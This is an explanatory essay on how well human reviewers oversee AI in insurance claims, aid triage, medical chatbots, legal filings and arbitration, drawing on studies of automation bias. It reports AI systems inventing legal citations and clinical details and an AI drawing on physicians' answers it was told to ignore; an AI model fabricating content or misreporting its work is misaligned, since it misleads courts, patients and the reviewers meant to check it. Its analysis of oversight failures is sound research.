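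Cigna says that it uses technology to verify coding, according to The Hospitalist. The company has also argued that the review denies nobody care because it happens after treatment. This defence has some merit, since reading the whole file may not change the answer if a policy never covers a test for a given diagnosis. But the code on a claim is a crude summary, and the file may show why the doctor ordered the test. A denial after treatment can also leave the patient with an unexpected bill. Former employees said that the tests typically cost a few hundred dollars and that Cigna knew many patients would pay rather than appeal.

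Two members of Cigna health plans sued in a federal court in California, alleging that the company broke state rules requiring a thorough, fair and objective review. ProPublica reported the review times from the company's own records.

SB 1120, which came later, requires the reviewer to consider the patient's history, and a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a claim could hardly do that. A violation would be hard to notice, because each patient's doctor receives a single signed letter that doesn't show that the same person signed nearly 3,000 others that day. A regulator would have to count how many letters each reviewer signed, or ask the insurer for logs that record whether the reviewer opened the file and for how long.

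### Delay that works as a refusal

A long enough delay is in effect a refusal that no clinician has had to sign. Hanson describes letters from CMS to WISeR companies that contain several examples from early 2026. Genzeon, the company for New Jersey, had 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some of them 23 days old. Zyter, in Arizona, had sent no decision letters by late February. EFF, the digital-rights group that obtained the letters through a lawsuit, found a report of one request that had gone unanswered for 83 days. A survey of 16 hospitals in Washington State found that procedures that once took about two weeks to complete were taking four to eight weeks just to get approval.

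Genzeon told CMS that it took full responsibility and had resolved most of the causes. Zyter said its problems were technical and had not affected the clinical review. Hanson notes that the letters do not establish whether anyone lost necessary care. A rushed launch explains the backlogs, which kept patients waiting, at least as well as greed does, because a company earns nothing from a case it has not decided.

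Innovaccer, the company responsible for Ohio, planned a better response to the same problem. About a month before the launch, it told CMS that its software was not ready and that it would approve every request until the software was. Medicare would pay for some unnecessary injections in the meantime, but under asymmetric authority this is the right way to fail, because wrongly approving a request does less harm than wrongly refusing one.

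SB 1120 bars software from delaying care, but the deadline for the human decision starts only once the insurer has received the information it requested and reasonably needs. An insurer can gain time by asking for another document. The law limits this by allowing only reasonably necessary requests and by requiring an insurer that will miss the deadline to explain what is missing and when it expects to decide. It does not automatically approve a request if the insurer fails to respond by the deadline. Automatic approval would give insurers a strong reason to hire enough reviewers, though unanswered requests for supplier payments or dangerous drugs would have to be refused instead.

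The problem is harder in humanitarian aid, because there isn't enough money to approve everyone. *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) proposes software that ranks households and suggests how much help each should get. The system may build a queue for human review but "may not reject anyone on its own". A person judges the cases, can veto the system's choices, and sets how much weight it gives to different kinds of need. Nowak has tested the design mainly on an artificial population and has not trained it on real decisions. In three of four real household surveys, the software's need scores broadly matched families' food consumption, but some agreement was guaranteed because the scores are partly based on food consumption.

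When an agency has a fixed budget, a low enough place in the queue has the same effect as a refusal. Suppose the agency can afford to help 300 of 1,000 households, and its staff work down the queue until the money runs out. The household in 700th place gets nothing, although nobody has rejected it and perhaps nobody has looked at its case.

The order of the queue therefore deserves as much scrutiny as the final decisions. Nowak's software favours plans that meet the most need per dollar, but it measures need per household, regardless of size. Meeting the same proportion of need scores the same for eight adults as for two, but costs roughly three times as much under the paper's cost formula, so large families tend to be placed lower in the queue. Nowak discloses this, so an agency can correct it. Staff could also review a random sample from the bottom of the queue before spending the last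 of the money.

### Staff targets tied to the prediction

An insurer can also give its reviewers time, information and formal authority, and then penalise them for using that authority. This is part of the dispute over nH Predict, an algorithm that UnitedHealth has used for people in Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to traditional Medicare. The algorithm estimates how long a patient leaving hospital will need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre.

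Patients and the families of patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. In the Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), they allege that they paid for a claims review UnitedHealth had promised, and that the company used nH Predict instead. UnitedHealth has said publicly that the tool does not make coverage decisions and is a guide to the care a patient may need.

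Both descriptions could fit the same workflow. The news site STAT reported in 2023 that managers at naviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary that ran the tool, had told staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the predicted length. For a 20-day prediction, 1% is less than five hours. If the target applied to each patient, a clinician could not allow one extra day without missing it. If it applied to the average, longer stays for some patients would have to be offset by shorter stays for others. A person would make every decision, including every refusal, but under pressure to match the algorithm's prediction. Langer and Sterz's test of effective oversight requires the person to have control, knowledge and intentions that fit the role, and a target like this undermines those intentions.

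The court has not decided whether any of this happened as the plaintiffs describe. In February 2025, the judge allowed some of their claims to proceed, according to Law360's page on *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*. In March 2026, the court ordered the company to hand over documents about the algorithm, as Health Law Weekly reported in *U.S. Court in Minnesota Says UnitedHealth Must Produce AI Details* (2026). The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until September to submit expert evidence for a class action, which would let them sue on behalf of everyone in their position. UnitedHealth also revised its defence in 2026, in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026).

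Actual stays could be close to the predictions because staff were held to them or because the algorithm was very accurate, and comparing the two would not show which. The underwriters' agreement rate could mislead for the same reason. Records of how managers set targets, and of what happened to staff who missed them, would be better evidence. An insurer that wants its clinicians to use their own judgement can avoid the question by not measuring them against the prediction.

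## Having a professional review and sign what the system drafts

A clinician reviewing an insurance request mostly answers yes or no, but much professional work ends in a document, such as a treatment plan, a court filing or an arbitration award. Software can draft these in minutes. The usual way to keep a person in charge is *pre-release review*, in which someone checks and approves each draft before it takes effect. This is A2 on Liu and Liu's scale.

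Whether the professional can find a mistake depends largely on what they can compare the draft with. A lawyer can look up a judgment that the software cites. A doctor reviewing the software's summary of its own interview with a patient has a harder job, because the patient is no longer there to ask.

### From interview to approved message

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes this procedure in unusual detail. The researchers built g-AMIE, a version of Google's experimental medical chatbot AMIE that interviews patients by text but leaves the diagnosis to a doctor.

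g-AMIE asks about symptoms and medical history, forms a list of possible diagnoses and asks more questions to narrow it. It then gives the patient a summary to correct. After the chat, it writes a case note and a draft message to the patient with a diagnosis and next steps. The note follows a standard medical format, with sections for the patient's account, the measurable findings, the assessment and the plan.

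During the chat, g-AMIE is not allowed to give individual medical advice. Vedadi and colleagues define this as a diagnosis for a particular patient, or a recommendation of treatment, tests, referrals or lifestyle changes tailored to that patient. A chatbot tuned to be helpful may give such advice when worried patients press for answers, so a separate program screens each reply before the patient sees it. The program rewrites any reply that contains advice, making up to three attempts.

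The doctor later opens the case on a screen called the clinician cockpit, which the researchers designed with ten outpatient physicians. It shows the full transcript next to the note and the draft message. The doctor can edit the note and the message but not the transcript, and then either approves the message or asks the patient to come back for a follow-up consultation. Approving the message authorises the diagnosis and the plan, and the doctor remains accountable for both.

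The researchers kept both the original and the edited drafts. A clinic could easily forget to do this, but without both versions it cannot tell whether its reviewers are improving the drafts.

### Sixty simulated consultations

To test the design, actors played patients in 60 scripted cases. Only half involved conditions that UK guidance expects physician associates to handle independently. The actors went through each case three times: with g-AMIE, with an early-career primary care doctor, and with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The two human groups had 20 people each, worked under the same ban on advice as g-AMIE, and wrote the same documents.

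Another 20 doctors, with a median of 12 years' experience, reviewed the results in the cockpit. They did not know whether a person or g-AMIE had conducted the interview, and they were told to act as if they were accountable for the outcome. Independent doctors then rated the interviews, the documents and the reviewers' decisions.

| Result | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career doctors |
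|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews without individual advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Warning symptoms covered | 64.2% | 51.7% | 40.0% |
| Correct condition ranked first | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Messages approved, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Good overall quality after review | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |

g-AMIE did well, but the comparison flatters it. Doctors normally examine people, talk to them and tell them what they think is wrong, and none of the human participants had training in typing out an interview while withholding their opinion. Vedadi and colleagues say that the study probably underestimates clinicians and should not be read as a measure of their ordinary work.

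The ban on advice is also hard to apply. In one case, g-AMIE told a patient that a more detailed log of blood pressure readings would be helpful, which is arguably a recommendation. When three people labelled 1,309 turns of earlier conversations for medical advice, they agreed 80% of the time, but only one evaluator judged each interview in the main study.

The reviewers' edits made g-AMIE's diagnoses worse more often than better, reducing their quality in 13 of the 60 cases and improving it in only four. Their edits to the early-career doctors' drafts improved the diagnosis in 12 cases. Independent raters thought the reviewer had made the right decision in half of g-AMIE's cases. In 43.3%, they thought the reviewer had not edited the message appropriately, and in the remaining 6.7% there was too little information to send one.

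The decline is not enough to conclude that the doctor should have left the drafts alone. Some of it may be regression towards the mean, because a draft that scores unusually high by chance will tend to score lower on a second rating even if nobody makes it worse. Reviewers also cut g-AMIE's long explanations, and the raters may have valued brevity less than the reviewers did. The edits improved the plans for follow-up care and corrected details that g-AMIE had invented. Such errors could matter, as when one note left out a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and used its absence to argue against an inflamed gallbladder. Still, the study gives little support to the assumption that a doctor's review reliably improves a good draft.

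Reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 40% less of a doctor's time than a full text consultation took in an earlier study. If a full consultation takes 20 minutes and a review takes 12, a doctor could handle 30 patients in six hours instead of 18. But reviewers declined to send the message in 6.7% of cases, and if each of those patients needs a full consultation, the total falls to 27. That is still a large gain, but reviewers found the work mentally demanding and might not keep up this pace for six hours.

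In interviews, several of them also said that the cockpit gave them too few ways to contact the patient directly or escalate a case. Training and a better interface might improve their decisions. Google's parent company, Alphabet, funded the study and employed all of its authors. The study also used scripted cases with known answers, which are more clear-cut than those in a real clinic.

### A physician watching every conversation

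In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) tried AMIE with 100 real patients at a primary care practice in Boston between April and November 2025. The patients had booked urgent appointments and chatted with AMIE up to five days beforehand. AMIE gave them possible diagnoses to discuss with their doctor, and nobody approved its messages before the patients read them.

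Instead, a physician watched each conversation live through a shared screen. The physician had to interrupt if any of four things happened:

1. Someone was at immediate risk of harm.
2. The interaction caused the patient significant emotional distress.
3. The physician saw a potential for clinical harm in the conversation.
4. The patient asked to stop.

Afterwards, the physician spoke to the patient and corrected any errors, so a patient could receive wrong information but would usually have it only until the chat ended. According to Vedadi and colleagues, the telehealth company Alan uses a looser form of review for its chatbot Mo. A doctor has 15 minutes to rate each of Mo's replies and can edit them or take over the chat.

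The physicians in Boston never had to stop a conversation. They made remarks to three patients, once to rule out a possible emergency, once to explain when to seek emergency care, and once because AMIE had described a past operation as upcoming. Zero stops in 100 conversations is encouraging, but it is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%, or as many as 300 stops a year at a clinic that held 10,000 such conversations.

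The patients were also relatively low-risk. The study excluded emergencies, pregnant patients and people seeking help with their mental health, and none of the participants needed emergency care. For two people, the clinic had listed another reason for the visit, but their real concern turned out to involve pregnancy or mental health, and they left the study partway through. Screening patients by the stated reason for their appointment will therefore miss some of the people it is meant to exclude.

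AMIE's list included the eventual diagnosis in 88 of the 98 patients who went on to see a doctor, but its first suggestion was right in only 55. A doctor who always signed the first suggestion would have been wrong about 43 patients. The figure of 88 may be too high, because in 52 cases no test confirmed the diagnosis, and the doctor who made it may already have read AMIE's suggestions.

Those doctors could question and examine the patient themselves, although AMIE's suggestions may still have influenced them. In 16 of the 60 surveys they returned, they said they had not had a chance to read AMIE's transcript or summary. This did little harm because they were going to see the patient anyway, whereas in the g-AMIE design, a doctor who skipped the transcript would have only the draft to rely on.

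Live supervision takes too much staff time to be a general solution. The clinic needed one physician to watch the chat and another clinician to see the patient, which is more staff time than an ordinary appointment takes. Live supervision makes more sense as a temporary way to find out what goes wrong.

### What a lawyer's signature certifies

Lawyers were signing drafts written by other people long before AI. Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a lawyer to sign every filing. By presenting the filing to the court, the lawyer certifies that, after a reasonable inquiry, they believe the legal arguments have a proper basis and the factual claims are supported by evidence or probably will be.

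In July 2024, the American Bar Association explained how existing professional duties apply to generative AI. UNC Law Library's *ABA Formal Opinion 512* lists competence, confidentiality, honesty towards courts and supervision among them. Under the opinion, the amount of checking required depends on the task, so a list of ideas for a meeting needs less than a legal brief. Before submitting anything to a court, a lawyer must review the AI's analysis and citations and correct any errors. Florida has since written part of this into its court rules. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), anyone filing there must verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited".

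The High Court of Justice said in *Ayinde v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025) that lawyers in England and Wales who use AI for legal research must check the results against an authoritative source, such as the National Archives' database of judgments, before using them in professional work. The same duty applies to lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research, just as it would if they relied on a trainee's research.

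The judgment covered two cases. In the first, a junior barrister representing a man who needed housing cited five cases that do not exist. The reference number of one belonged to a real judgment about a charity's business rates. When the other side complained, the barrister drafted a reply that dismissed the problem as "cosmetic errors". The supervising solicitor asked only for "I" and "me" to be changed to "we", then approved the reply. He did not find out whether the cases existed, even though the other side had just written to tell him that they did not.

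The barrister denied using AI. The court thought she had either included fake cases deliberately or used AI and untruthfully denied it. Either would be contempt of court, but the judges decided not to start proceedings, partly because she was so junior and there were questions about her supervision. They referred her and the solicitor to their regulators.

The other case was a claim for £89.4 million. The client had researched the law with AI tools, and his solicitor submitted the results to the court without checking them. Of the 45 citations, 18 were to cases that do not exist. One of the fake judgments was attributed to the judge considering the application. The court accepted that the solicitor had not known the cases were fake, but held that a lawyer cannot rely on a client for the accuracy of legal citations. It also referred him to his regulator.

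The judges also disagreed with a tribunal that had suggested asking an AI tool not to answer if it was unsure, because they did not think this materially reduced the risk. They had a good example in *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 New York case that made the problem famous. After the judge ordered a lawyer to produce the decisions he had cited, the lawyer asked ChatGPT to summarise them, and it produced more invented text. The judge imposed a $5,000 sanction on two lawyers and their firm.

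### More than 2,000 cases

The French lawyer Damien Charlotin maintains a database of court decisions that deal with AI-invented material, mostly fake citations. On 10 October 2026 it listed 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to the software company Vaquill. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at about 712 in late December, so the database has since grown by roughly five cases a day. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, by the barrister Matthew Lee (2026), counted 100 suspected or confirmed UK cases by late October.

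These figures do not show how often AI-assisted filings contain fake citations, because nobody knows how many such filings there are, and the database includes a case only if a court notices the problem and writes about it. In June 2026, when the database held 1,598 cases, only 496 involved licensed lawyers, according to American Legal Blogger. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, found that people representing themselves account for most of the US cases. Charlotin's database shows that courts have let some of them off with a warning.

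Lawyers usually fare worse. Courts have fined them, made them pay the other side's costs and reported them to professional regulators. Law360 Pulse's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use* reports on a Florida lawyer whose filings contained at least 46 hallucinations. A federal judge in New York went further and imposed sanctions that ended a case. According to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*, the judge then ordered the lawyer responsible to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the problem.

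Fake cases are the easiest errors to find. Cronkite News (2025) reported that 12 of the 19 cases cited in a Social Security appeal in Arizona were "fabricated, misleading, or unsupported". The misleading citations take longer to expose because the cases exist and someone has to read them. Other errors don't involve case law. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* describes an appeal in which ChatGPT had invented police testimony. A lawyer could look up every citation in such a filing and still miss the error, because finding it requires checking the trial record.

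Some lawyers have failed to check a draft even after a warning. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who learned that quotations in his filing did not exist. He removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. He led the AI subcommittee at a firm that had adopted rules on AI and trained over 200 of its staff. The court fined him $2,500 and did not penalise the firm.

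The opposing side often catches what the signer missed, as it did in *Mata* and the housing case, but it is less likely to do so if it uses AI just as carelessly. *Judge kicks lawyers off cases are finding out both were using AI* (Amir, June 2026) reported that a judge had removed lawyers after discovering that both sides had used AI to argue.

Sanctions have not eliminated the problem. It is harder to say whether they have reduced it, because many more people now use AI to write legal documents, and the number of cases might have grown faster without sanctions.

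### An arbitration award that software drafts

Arbitration is a private alternative to court in which both sides agree to accept an arbitrator's decision, called an award. The American Arbitration Association and its international division (together, AAA-ICDR) launched an "AI arbitrator" on 3 November 2025, according to Dominic Sinnott of the law firm Gowling WLG. A human arbitrator still issues every award.

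The service started with two-party construction disputes that an arbitrator can decide from documents alone. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer says AAA-ICDR trained the system on more than 1,500 real construction awards. The American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* sets out the procedure. Suppose a subcontractor claims $40,000 for extra digging, and the main contractor replies that it never received the written notice their contract requires.

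1. Both companies agree to use the AI arbitrator and submit their arguments and evidence. If either objects, they get an ordinary arbitration.
2. The system summarises the submissions, and the companies check the summary. If it omits the email in which the subcontractor gave notice, the subcontractor can point this out.
3. The system analyses the evidence, applies the law and drafts an award with references to the documents.
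4. A human arbitrator with special training reviews the draft, revises it where necessary and issues the final award.

The second step is sensible, and the medical and legal examples mostly lack it. The companies know their own case better than the arbitrator does, and each has a strong interest in correcting a summary that hurts it. g-AMIE's patients could also correct a summary, but they might not know which symptoms matter.

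The companies never see the draft award, however. If it wrongly concludes that an email does not count as written notice, only the human arbitrator can catch the mistake before the award becomes final. Courts in the United States can overturn an award only on narrow grounds, which generally do not include an ordinary legal error, so the arbitrator is usually the last person to check the reasoning.

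The association makes the arbitrator "ultimately responsible for detecting and correcting any deficiencies" before issuing the award. It describes the arbitrator reviewing the system's analysis, but does not say that they must read all the original documents. Reading those documents is much of the work the system is supposed to save. An arbitrator who reads only the draft and the passages it cites can confirm that those passages exist, but will not notice an important document that the draft leaves out.

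AAA-ICDR reports that in early testing the service cut the time to resolve a dispute by 20 to 25% and the cost by at least 35%. Those figures, published before the launch, do not show how often human arbitrators changed the draft or whether the arbitrators would have reached the same result without it. AAA-ICDR planned to extend the service to other industries and larger claims during 2026, according to Akin Gump's *International Arbitration*. Data on how often arbitrators change drafts would be more useful in deciding whether to expand than data on savings.

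### What the signer can check the draft against

| Who signs | What they can check that the system did not produce | What this leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor reviewing a g-AMIE case | The patient's answers in the transcript | What the patient would have said if g-AMIE had asked something else |
| Lawyer filing a brief | Published judgments, statutes and the trial record | Whether the court will accept the argument |
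| Arbitrator issuing an award | The contract and the parties' documents, as well as the law | Which of two reasonable readings is right |

The doctor is in the weakest position because g-AMIE chose the questions. The transcript is good evidence of what the patient said, so the doctor can use it to correct a symptom that g-AMIE got wrong. But g-AMIE covered only about two-thirds of the warning symptoms listed in the scripts, though a good doctor would not ask about all of them either. If g-AMIE never asks about chest pain, neither the transcript nor the note will mention any, and both may look complete. The doctor has to think of the missing question and call the patient back. A clinic could make this easier by listing next to the note the standard warning symptoms that g-AMIE did not ask about.

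The system's explanation of its own reasoning is a poor substitute for professional review. Brodeur and colleagues found that AMIE's confidence rose during a conversation whether or not it was heading towards the right diagnosis. They did not show its reasoning to the doctors, mainly because it was too long to read before an appointment.

The arbitrator has everything needed to decide the case from scratch, but the draft already contains a conclusion. AAA-ICDR could have arbitrators read the submissions and write down a provisional result before opening the draft. This would reduce the savings, so AAA-ICDR might require it only for a random sample of cases, which would also show how often the draft changes an arbitrator's mind.

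Lawyers are well placed to check a draft because judgments are public and take minutes to look up. The thousands of cases in Charlotin's database therefore suggest that giving reviewers an independent source does not ensure they open it. Some lawyers may think they have already checked the source because their AI tool searches a legal database. Such tools still gave wrong answers 17 to 33% of the time in tests published in 2025, according to UNC Law Library, so lawyers still have to read the judgment itself rather than rely on a summary.

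An ordinary program can do part of this work without a lawyer. It can look up each citation in a database of judgments and flag any it doesn't find, without generating any text. In the £89.4 million claim, this would have caught the 18 cases that do not exist, but someone would still have had to read the other 27.

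## Whether reviewers catch the system's errors

Any reviewer can correct the software's mistakes or wrongly change something it got right, and whether review is worth having depends on how often each happens. For example, a lawyer who looks up every citation in a draft will remove the fake ones, but a lawyer in a hurry may delete a real case after searching for it under the wrong name.

### What review does to the error rate

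Suppose software gets 5% of cases wrong, and a reviewer catches 60% of its errors but wrongly changes 2% of its correct outputs. In 1,000 cases, the software makes 50 errors, of which the reviewer fixes 30 and misses 20. The reviewer also introduces 19 errors by changing some of the 950 correct outputs. Reviewing all 1,000 cases therefore reduces the number of errors by 11, from 50 to 39, or 3.9% of cases.

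Write *e* for the software's error rate, *c* for the share of errors the reviewer catches and *w* for the share of correct outputs the reviewer wrongly changes. Then:

final error rate = e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × w

Review reduces errors only if e × c is greater than (1 − e) × w.

| Software's error rate | Errors caught | Correct outputs wrongly changed | Final error rate | Effect of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
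| 5% | 60% | 2% | 3.9% | Helpful |
| 5% | 38% | 2% | 5.0% | None |
| 5% | 20% | 2% | 5.9% | Harmful |
| 1% | 60% | 2% | 2.4% | Harmful |
| 1% | 60% | 0.2% | 0.6% | Helpful |

A reviewer who catches 60% of errors and spoils 2% of correct outputs adds more errors than they remove when the software's error rate is below about 3.2%. If a company improves its software from 5% errors to 1% and keeps this reviewer, the final error rate is 2.4%, compared with 1% without review. The reviewer is as accurate as before but has fewer errors to catch and more correct outputs to spoil.

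This formula treats all errors as equally bad, even though they often aren't. At a 1% error rate, the same reviewer prevents six software errors per 1,000 cases and adds about 20 new ones. If the software's errors are dangerous prescriptions and the reviewer's are needless phone calls to a doctor, the review is still well worth doing. The formula also assumes that a reviewer who notices an error replaces it with the right answer. In practice, the doctors who edited g-AMIE's drafts made its diagnoses worse more often than better.

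### How often people miss errors

Most experiments focus on the share of errors that people catch. Researchers give professionals advice that is sometimes wrong and count how often the professionals follow the wrong advice.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Few hospitals would keep a product that was wrong 30% of the time, so the experiment is better evidence of how people respond to a bad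 suggestion than of how often they will get one.

A system can also get worse while people are using it. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes a randomised trial of this, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026. The researchers gave 48 physicians an AI to help them classify heart sounds, then lowered its reliability in steps from 90% to 60%, 50% and zero. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only six volunteered that the system had got worse, and only 18 said so when asked directly.

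Some of the fall was unavoidable, because the physicians no longer had good advice from the AI, and in the last stage the researchers also deliberately mismatched the audio and visual cues. Comparing the physicians with the AI alone is more revealing. At the start, they were right slightly less often than the AI, so they would have done better to accept every suggestion. At the end, every suggestion was wrong, so every correct answer came from a physician who had rejected one. Their review had become essential, but most of them had not noticed that the AI's suggestions had got worse.

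Neely points out that the study tested one skill in a laboratory, that 38% of the participants were still in training, and that real systems usually fail less abruptly. A slower decline might do less damage each day but would probably be even harder to notice.

Invented details in a long text may be harder to catch than a wrong classification. Ashoo (2026) reports in *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* that junior clinicians in a September 2026 study caught only 15.8% of the hallucinations in medical information from GPT-4o. About 13% of the clinicians caught none, and detection did not improve when the stakes were higher. When software is wrong 5% of the time, a reviewer who catches 15.8% of its errors does more harm than good if they also introduce errors into more than about one in 120 correct outputs. The study did not include senior doctors, who may do better.

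General training in AI is not enough to make reviewers catch the system's errors reliably. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. Those physicians chose the right diagnosis 76.1% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the others. If they also scored 90.5% on the three cases with sound advice, they must have scored about 62% on the three with bad advice. Some of those correct answers may have come from physicians who never saw the bad advice, because only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. Ashoo takes the trial to show that the course made no difference,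 but the trial cannot show that because every participant had taken the course.

### Reviewers who are told that the system discriminates

Errors are harder to define in hiring and lending, where a system can predict reasonably well and still treat people unfairly. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested whether human oversight prevents such unfairness. They showed 12 pairs of applicants to each of 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Some chose between the applicants without AI recommendations. Others received recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, or from a "generic" one that used both and strongly favoured men.

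The professionals were equally likely to follow either AI, even though the researchers had told them that relying on the generic AI might lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed how much each applicant's gender and nationality had counted.

The participants had a reason to follow the generic AI. Their pay depended on how well their chosen applicant performed a task or how much money the applicant returned, and the generic AI was the more accurate predictor in the researchers' tests. In later interviews and workshops, participants said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. A bank that rewards loan officers only for repayment should expect them to behave similarly.

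Reviewers also overrode good recommendations in line with their own preferences, which kept the fair AI from reducing bias by nationality, though it did reduce gender bias. Germans tended to prefer German applicants, and Italians preferred Italian ones. The EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it. The tasks were artificial, since the "borrowers" were people playing a game with small sums. But the reviewers were professionals, and over half of them often used decision-support software at work.

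### When review helps

Some professionals resist bad advice well. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports on an August 2026 study in which nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care physicians, used an AI tool to diagnose skin conditions. The physicians' accuracy held steady even when the AI gave a convincing explanation for a wrong answer. Medical students deferred to the AI more. Orson Xu, who led the study, thinks experienced doctors can test an explanation against what they already know, while other people treat the explanation as part of the evidence.

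AI can also improve doctors' decisions. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave 70 US physicians a version of GPT-4 that compared its analysis of a case with theirs. Physicians scored 75% without AI, 82% when they gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, and 85% when they saw the AI's first. In the group that answered first, the score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

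This is encouraging for a hospital deciding whether to use AI. If the hospital is deciding whether a doctor should check the AI, the relevant comparison is with the AI alone, which scored 87%. The difference between that score and either physician group's score could easily be due to chance, so the trial doesn't show that the doctors made the AI worse, but it gives no sign that they made it better. The trial took place in the winter of 2024–25, and newer models leave less room for a reviewer to improve on them.

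Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern when they combined 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The Moscow radiologists, who were more accurate than the software, fit this pattern well.

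A reviewer who is less accurate on average may still have information that the software lacks. A loan officer can phone an applicant and learn that last year's drop in income was due to parental leave. HIIG, a research institute in Berlin, similarly found human judgement indispensable in ambiguous cases when it studied credit lending. This is a much stronger argument for giving such cases to people who can gather more information than for having them reread every file the software has already processed.

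### Green's critique

Ben Green argues in a 2022 paper on 41 policies for algorithms in government that people cannot provide the oversight the policies require. By relying on this oversight, the policies make it easier for governments to adopt algorithms that would otherwise seem too unreliable or controversial.

If a city wanted software to score families for child-welfare investigations, few councillors would let the software open an investigation by itself. They would object much less if a caseworker could overrule the score, even if caseworkers rarely recognised a bad one. If an investigation then harmed a family, the caseworker might become the kind of scapegoat that Gaube and colleagues warn about.

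In medicine, too, the FDA, the EU and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before anyone acts on them, according to BMJ Future Health (2026). *The Myth of Effortless Clinical Documentation Automation*, a paper on software that writes up medical consultations, warns that clinicians may be held responsible for notes they did not fully write and may have to look for omissions that the text does not reveal.

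Green proposes requiring an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that people can oversee it as planned. The public could examine both the justification and the evidence before the agency went ahead.

Others accept that people are unreliable monitors but think better-designed work can fix much of the problem. *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark* (Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter, 2024) suggests design strategies to make clinicians' vigilance more effective. The legal scholar Nicholson Price, in an interview with Michigan Law, distinguishes asking a doctor to double-check results for accuracy from giving the doctor some other role, and wants hospitals to monitor how well the person and the AI perform together.

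Price also thinks some medical AI should work without a doctor checking it. According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026), he argues that such systems could expand access to care and rely less on overextended clinicians. He therefore wants regulators to test how AI performs with minimal supervision. Clinics without a specialist would benefit little from software that is safe only when a specialist checks it.

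Green and those who favour better design both want evidence that reviewers catch errors. They differ mainly over whether to use the system before that evidence exists. Green would not, while a hospital that expects to improve its review process may launch first. Waiting is safer, because a hospital can test its reviewers on old cases before launch at little cost, and hospitals have a poor record of checking afterwards.

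### Remedies

The most popular remedy is to have reviewers make their own judgement before they see the software's, but the evidence for it is mixed. Xu's study supports it, since even physicians deferred more to the AI when they saw its answer first. In the heart-sound trial, judging first did not improve performance. In the last stage of that trial, when the AI was always wrong, physicians who had judged first were right 52% of the time, against 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. In Everett and colleagues' trial, the order made no significant difference to the overall score, and physicians who saw the AI's answer first did better on the final diagnosis and next steps.

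Having reviewers judge a case before they see the AI's answer probably helps when their unaided judgement is good and the AI is often wrong. But the reviewer's answer can also influence the AI's. In Everett and colleagues' trial, physicians who judged first pasted their answers into the AI, which had instructions to ignore them. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had been given them, and 3% of the time when it had not. An organisation that wants two independent opinions therefore has to hide the reviewer's answer from the AI as well as the AI's answer from the reviewer.

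Showing reviewers when to be suspicious looks more promising. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians diagnosed six cases with the help of ChatGPT's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings from three AI models of different families. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher.

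The traffic light directs attention to a few cases, which suits a busy reviewer. But the researchers inserted the errors by hand, so there was no particular reason for the rating models to make the same mistakes. In ordinary use, several models may make the same mistake and rate a wrong answer green, which would give the reviewer more reason to trust it.

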